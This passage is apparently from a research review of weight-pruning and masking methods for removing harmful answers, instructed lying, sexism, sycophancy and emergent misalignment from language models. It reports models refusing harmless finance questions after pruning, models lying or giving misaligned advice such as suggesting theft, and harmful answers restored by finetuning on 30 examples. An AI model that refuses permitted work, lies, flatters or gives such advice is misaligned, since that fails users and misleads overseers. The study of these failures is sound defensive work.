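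| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after | Qwen 14B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia accuracy | 68% → 64% | 69% → 65% |
| Average accuracy on reasoning and language tests | 63% → 58% | 66% → 62% |
| Perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |
| Refuses harmless questions about finance | 2.3% → 70.1% | 0% → 1.4% |
| Apologises before answering them | 0% → 0% | 0% → 73.0% |
| Refuses to judge whether a request is harmful | 2% → 18% | 0% → 91% |
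| Refuses to explain why a request is harmful | 50% → 100% | 1% → 99% |

Some of the removed weights evidently suppress refusals as well as support harmful answers. Finance is a sensitive test because some requests that models learn to refuse, such as help with insider trading, resemble legitimate ones. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning contain few such questions and can miss unwarranted refusals.

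Orgad and colleagues conclude that producing harmful content is largely separate from understanding it. When made to begin an answer instead of refusing, the pruned models could still explain why a request was harmful. Pruning lowered the explanations' scores on a five-point scale from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen 14B. Llama's judgement suffered more than its score suggests, since the share of harmless requests it labelled as harmful rose from 2% to 32%. Anyone using the pruned model to moderate content would have to deal with both the refusals and the false alarms.

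When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals, the pruned models often responded to harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text, so extra refusals do not fully explain the reduction in harmful answers.

### Transfer across types of harm

B-TAP masks transferred well between types of harm, whereas Ma and colleagues' masks for racial bias lost much of their effect in new settings. Orgad and colleagues selected weights using one type of request, such as writing malware, and tested the mask on others, such as hate speech or physical harm. They removed examples that belonged to both types. Almost every mask substantially reduced harmful answers of the other types, even with refusals disabled. The masks overlapped with one another, but hardly at all with the weights used to answer trivia questions.

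Safety training may explain this. It teaches a model to refuse many kinds of request together, which could tie them to the same weights. Checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from successive stages of training fit this explanation. With refusals disabled and trivia accuracy allowed to fall by at most ten points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the checkpoint finetuned on example answers, and by 94.1% in the next one, which had also been trained to prefer better answers over worse ones. The reduction was 39.7% in Mistral 7B, which follows instructions but has had no explicit safety training.

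Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons cannot fully separate the effects of safety training from those of additional training of any kind. But they suggest that a precise deletion may be possible only after earlier training has separated the unwanted behaviour from other abilities. A mask search might fail on a model without such training even if it works well on the model's safety-trained successor.

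The weights for harmful answers are also spread across many layers. Orgad and colleagues could disable refusals by pruning within five to seven consecutive blocks, which make up 11–16% of each model, but no such narrow range worked for harmful answers. On Llama, a range covering half the blocks matched the full mask, but on the two Qwen models half was not enough.

### Relearning from 30 examples

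Further finetuning largely restored the harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues trained the pruned models on just 30 examples of harmful requests with answers, which reversed much of the drop in the classifier's harmfulness scores. The pruned models must have kept most of the knowledge needed to give such answers, because 30 examples could hardly have taught it to them again.

The recovery was only partial. A language model judge rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, from 1 to 10. Finetuned models without pruning had a median score of 9, while those with pruning gave many more answers that scored between 1 and 4. Some of these had the layout and vocabulary of a harmful answer but left out the usable details. The automatic classifier often gave such answers almost the same score as complete ones, so it overstated the recovery.

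A B-TAP mask can reduce misuse of a model that users reach only through its operator's servers. The protection is much weaker if users can download the pruned weights, because anyone with a few harmful examples and the means to finetune the model can undo most of the deletion. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a defence ready for use.

### Weights that respond to instructions to lie

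Gradients are unnecessary if one can find weights by comparing a model's activity under two instructions. In October 2026, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues applied this idea to models that lie or give sexist answers when told to. For lying, they asked the same 25 general-knowledge questions with instructions to answer falsely and to answer truthfully. For some models, they added true-or-false statements or used them instead of the questions.

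For each input $j$ of a weight matrix, let $\bar{n}^F_j$ be its average activity under the false-answer instruction and $\bar{n}^T_j$ its average under the truthful one. The score of a weight is

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\bigl(v\,\bar{n}^F_j - (1-v)\,\bar{n}^T_j\bigr), \qquad v=\frac{r}{1+r}$$

With $r = 0.37$, the value for lying, $v$, is 0.27. An input must be more than about 2.7 times as active under the false-answer instruction for its weights to get positive scores. The bracket is 0.81 − 0.73 = 0.08 if the two activities are 3 and 1, and −0.19 if they are 2 and 1.

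The method selects the top 4% of weights in each matrix and rescales them:

$$W' = W \odot (1 + \alpha M)$$

$M$ is 1 for the weights the edit changes, which is the opposite of the convention for a pruning mask. Setting $\alpha=-1$ sets these weights to zero, $\alpha=-0.5$ halves them, and $\alpha=-1.25$ reduces them to a quarter of their size and flips their sign. Unless $\alpha=-1$, someone who knows $M$ and $\alpha$ can undo the edit, apart from rounding, by dividing the changed weights by $1+\alpha$.

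The table gives averages over five models with up to 8 billion weights. An answer counts as honest if it matches the one the unedited model gives when not told to lie.

| Method | Honest answers, LIARS' BENCH | Honest answers, AI Liar | Sexist answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 63.0% | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Added instruction to be honest or fair | 77.4% | 53.8% | 30.2% |
| Activation steering | 78.7% | 74.8% | 50.9% |
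| Mask from subtracting two rankings | 76.6% | 72.3% | – |
| Activation-contrast mask | 84.9% | 79.4% | 24.3% |

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. The contrast mask had the best average on all three measures, but it clearly beat the best alternative in honesty on only three of the five models. Combining the mask with an instruction to be fair lowered the rate of sexist answers further, to 11.9%.

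Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each model on validation data, so these averages do not show how well deletion alone would work. The mask's nominal size of 4% is also misleading, because few weights have positive scores and the method fills the rest of the mask with weights whose scores are close to zero or negative. Changing only the positive-score weights gave 85.0% honest answers on LIARS' BENCH, the same as the full mask in that comparison. Changing only the other weights in the mask gave 65.1%, close to the unedited models' rate.

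The edit mainly reduces obedience to one kind of instruction. Models that lie because of an incentive, rather than an order, lied as much as before. On Llama, the mask for sexism also made the model more honest when told to lie, so it must have affected weights that help the model follow both sexist instructions and instructions to lie. Four models became 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to comply with legitimate requests for false statements, as in fiction, usually correcting the facts instead. The sexism masks lowered scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

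Results also varied between single questions and longer conversations. In a separate multi-turn test, the share of honest answers rose from 21.4% to 90.3% on Llama but fell from 58.4% to 51.3% on Falcon 3. The method selects weights by how active their inputs are, not by their effect on the answer, so the same edit may have a different effect once earlier turns have changed the model's activity.

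### A sycophancy mask that weakens useful corrections

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used B-TAP to reduce sycophancy, which here means abandoning a correct answer because the user doubts it or suggests another. Removing 1,000 weights from Llama 3.1 8B with B-TAP lowered the rate of sycophancy on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, while removing 1,000 random weights left it at 57.4%. Instructing the model to resist such pressure worked better, lowering the rate to 21.8%.

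The mask also made the model less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources, such as textbooks and experts, when its first answer was wrong. A second search using only reliable sources and no user opinions selected about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original search with different examples gave 70–85% overlap, so B-TAP selects weights fairly consistently. The problem is that these weights serve both a useful ability and an unwanted one.

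### Pruning before harmful finetuning

Finetuning can also introduce harmful behaviour that nobody trained directly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025. They finetuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to programming. This misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course. General misbehaviour after such narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

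Orgad and colleagues tried to prevent it by pruning the model before finetuning. They used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports, and proceeded as follows for each:

1. Finetune a copy of the model on 5,000 examples of bad advice.
2. Let this copy answer 1,000 other questions on the same topic.
3. Use those answers to compute B-TAP scores for the original model, and remove the selected weights from it.
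4. Finetune the pruned model on the 5,000 examples.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the topic of the training data. Pruning reduced such answers for all three models and all three topics. For example, when a user said she had had enough of her husband, Qwen 14B suggested stealing from him to gain leverage after medical finetuning. The pruned version suggested couples therapy.

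The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice. On the 1,000 questions from step 2, a judge gave their answers almost the same scores for bad advice as those of the unpruned finetuned models. The mask therefore reduced the spread to other topics without blocking the training itself. Random pruning did not reduce the spread, and the masks against harmful answers reduced it only occasionally and by less. Pruning sometimes reduced ability as well. For example, Qwen 14B's coding scores dropped significantly after pruning for extreme sports.

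Harmful answers returned after training on 30 examples of exactly the behaviour that the mask had removed. Emergent misalignment stayed low after training on 5,000 examples of bad advice on one topic, which a model can learn to give without misbehaving elsewhere. The removal of a behaviour may therefore survive further training if that training does not directly reward the behaviour.

The procedure needs examples of the bad data in advance, and anyone who can identify such data could leave them out of finetuning instead. It is more useful if one mask also protects against data that nobody has recognised as harmful. There is some evidence for this, because pruning the weights that Orgad and colleagues identified using one topic often reduced emergent misalignment after finetuning on another.

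### Editing the weights after harmful finetuning

In July 2026, Nadaf reported that three ways of editing a trained model's weights had failed. Nadaf used Qwen 14B, one of the models in the B-TAP experiments, but edited directions in the model's internal numbers instead of choosing individual weights.

To find these directions, Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, differences in the model's activations reflect how it represents the speaker. For each of four topics, the four strongest directions of difference formed a "persona subspace" of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different topics overlapped far more than random ones would.

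Removing the persona directions from the model's activations throughout finetuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so the removal may have prevented it from representing a reckless adviser at all. Removing the directions only while a finetuned model was answering cut misalignment by about a third.

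The edits to the weights after finetuning worked less well:

- **Separating the disposition.** The first edit tried to remove a general disposition to misbehave while keeping the ability to portray a bad character. The ability to portray one fell at least as much as the disposition, though the test was too imprecise to settle the matter.
- **Subtracting the persona part of the change.** The second removed the part of finetuning's weight changes that lay along the persona directions. This part was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it brought no selective reduction in misalignment.
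- **Blocking the output.** The third altered the matrices that write each layer's results, so that they no longer wrote along the persona directions. Nadaf then added a persona vector at increasing strengths to see when misalignment returned. It returned at the same strength as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the newly measured persona directions lay in the space that the edit had cleared.

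All three edits translated persona directions into weights in the same way. Nadaf found that the resulting weight directions overlap with the direction of misalignment no more than expected by chance. Finetuning mostly changes the weights along a different set of directions, which the study did not edit after training.

The two studies therefore differ in much more than timing:

| | B-TAP before finetuning | Persona edits after finetuning |
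|---|---|---|
| What changes | Individual weights become zero | Whole directions disappear from matrices or weight changes |
| How the edit is chosen | By each weight's effect on misaligned answers | By the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers |
| Models | Three, with 8 to 32 billion weights | One, with 14 billion weights |
| How misalignment is measured | A judge rates new answers | Probabilities of prepared good and bad answers |
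| Outcome | Fewer misaligned answers | No lasting removal |

Another result from Nadaf suggests that timing may not be the main reason for the failures. Preventing the weights from moving along the persona directions during finetuning also had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the restriction. If these directions are the wrong ones to edit in the weights, an edit would fail whether it was made during or after training.

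A fairer comparison would apply B-TAP to a model that already shows emergent misalignment and score the weights using that model's misaligned answers on unrelated topics. If the mask removed the misbehaviour, the kind of edit would explain Nadaf's failures. If the mask failed but the same method worked before finetuning, timing would be the more likely explanation. Neither study includes this experiment.

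Other results show that deletion can work on a behaviour a model has already acquired. The masks against harmful answers and the shortcut masks on BERT both changed models that had finished training. But a behaviour that no longer appears in ordinary tests may still be easy to bring back. After Nadaf's third edit, a trigger prompt raised the relative probability of misaligned answers again, though this test used only one setting. A convincing test of removal would therefore include such prompts and a short round of finetuning, and measure how much of each it takes to bring the behaviour back.
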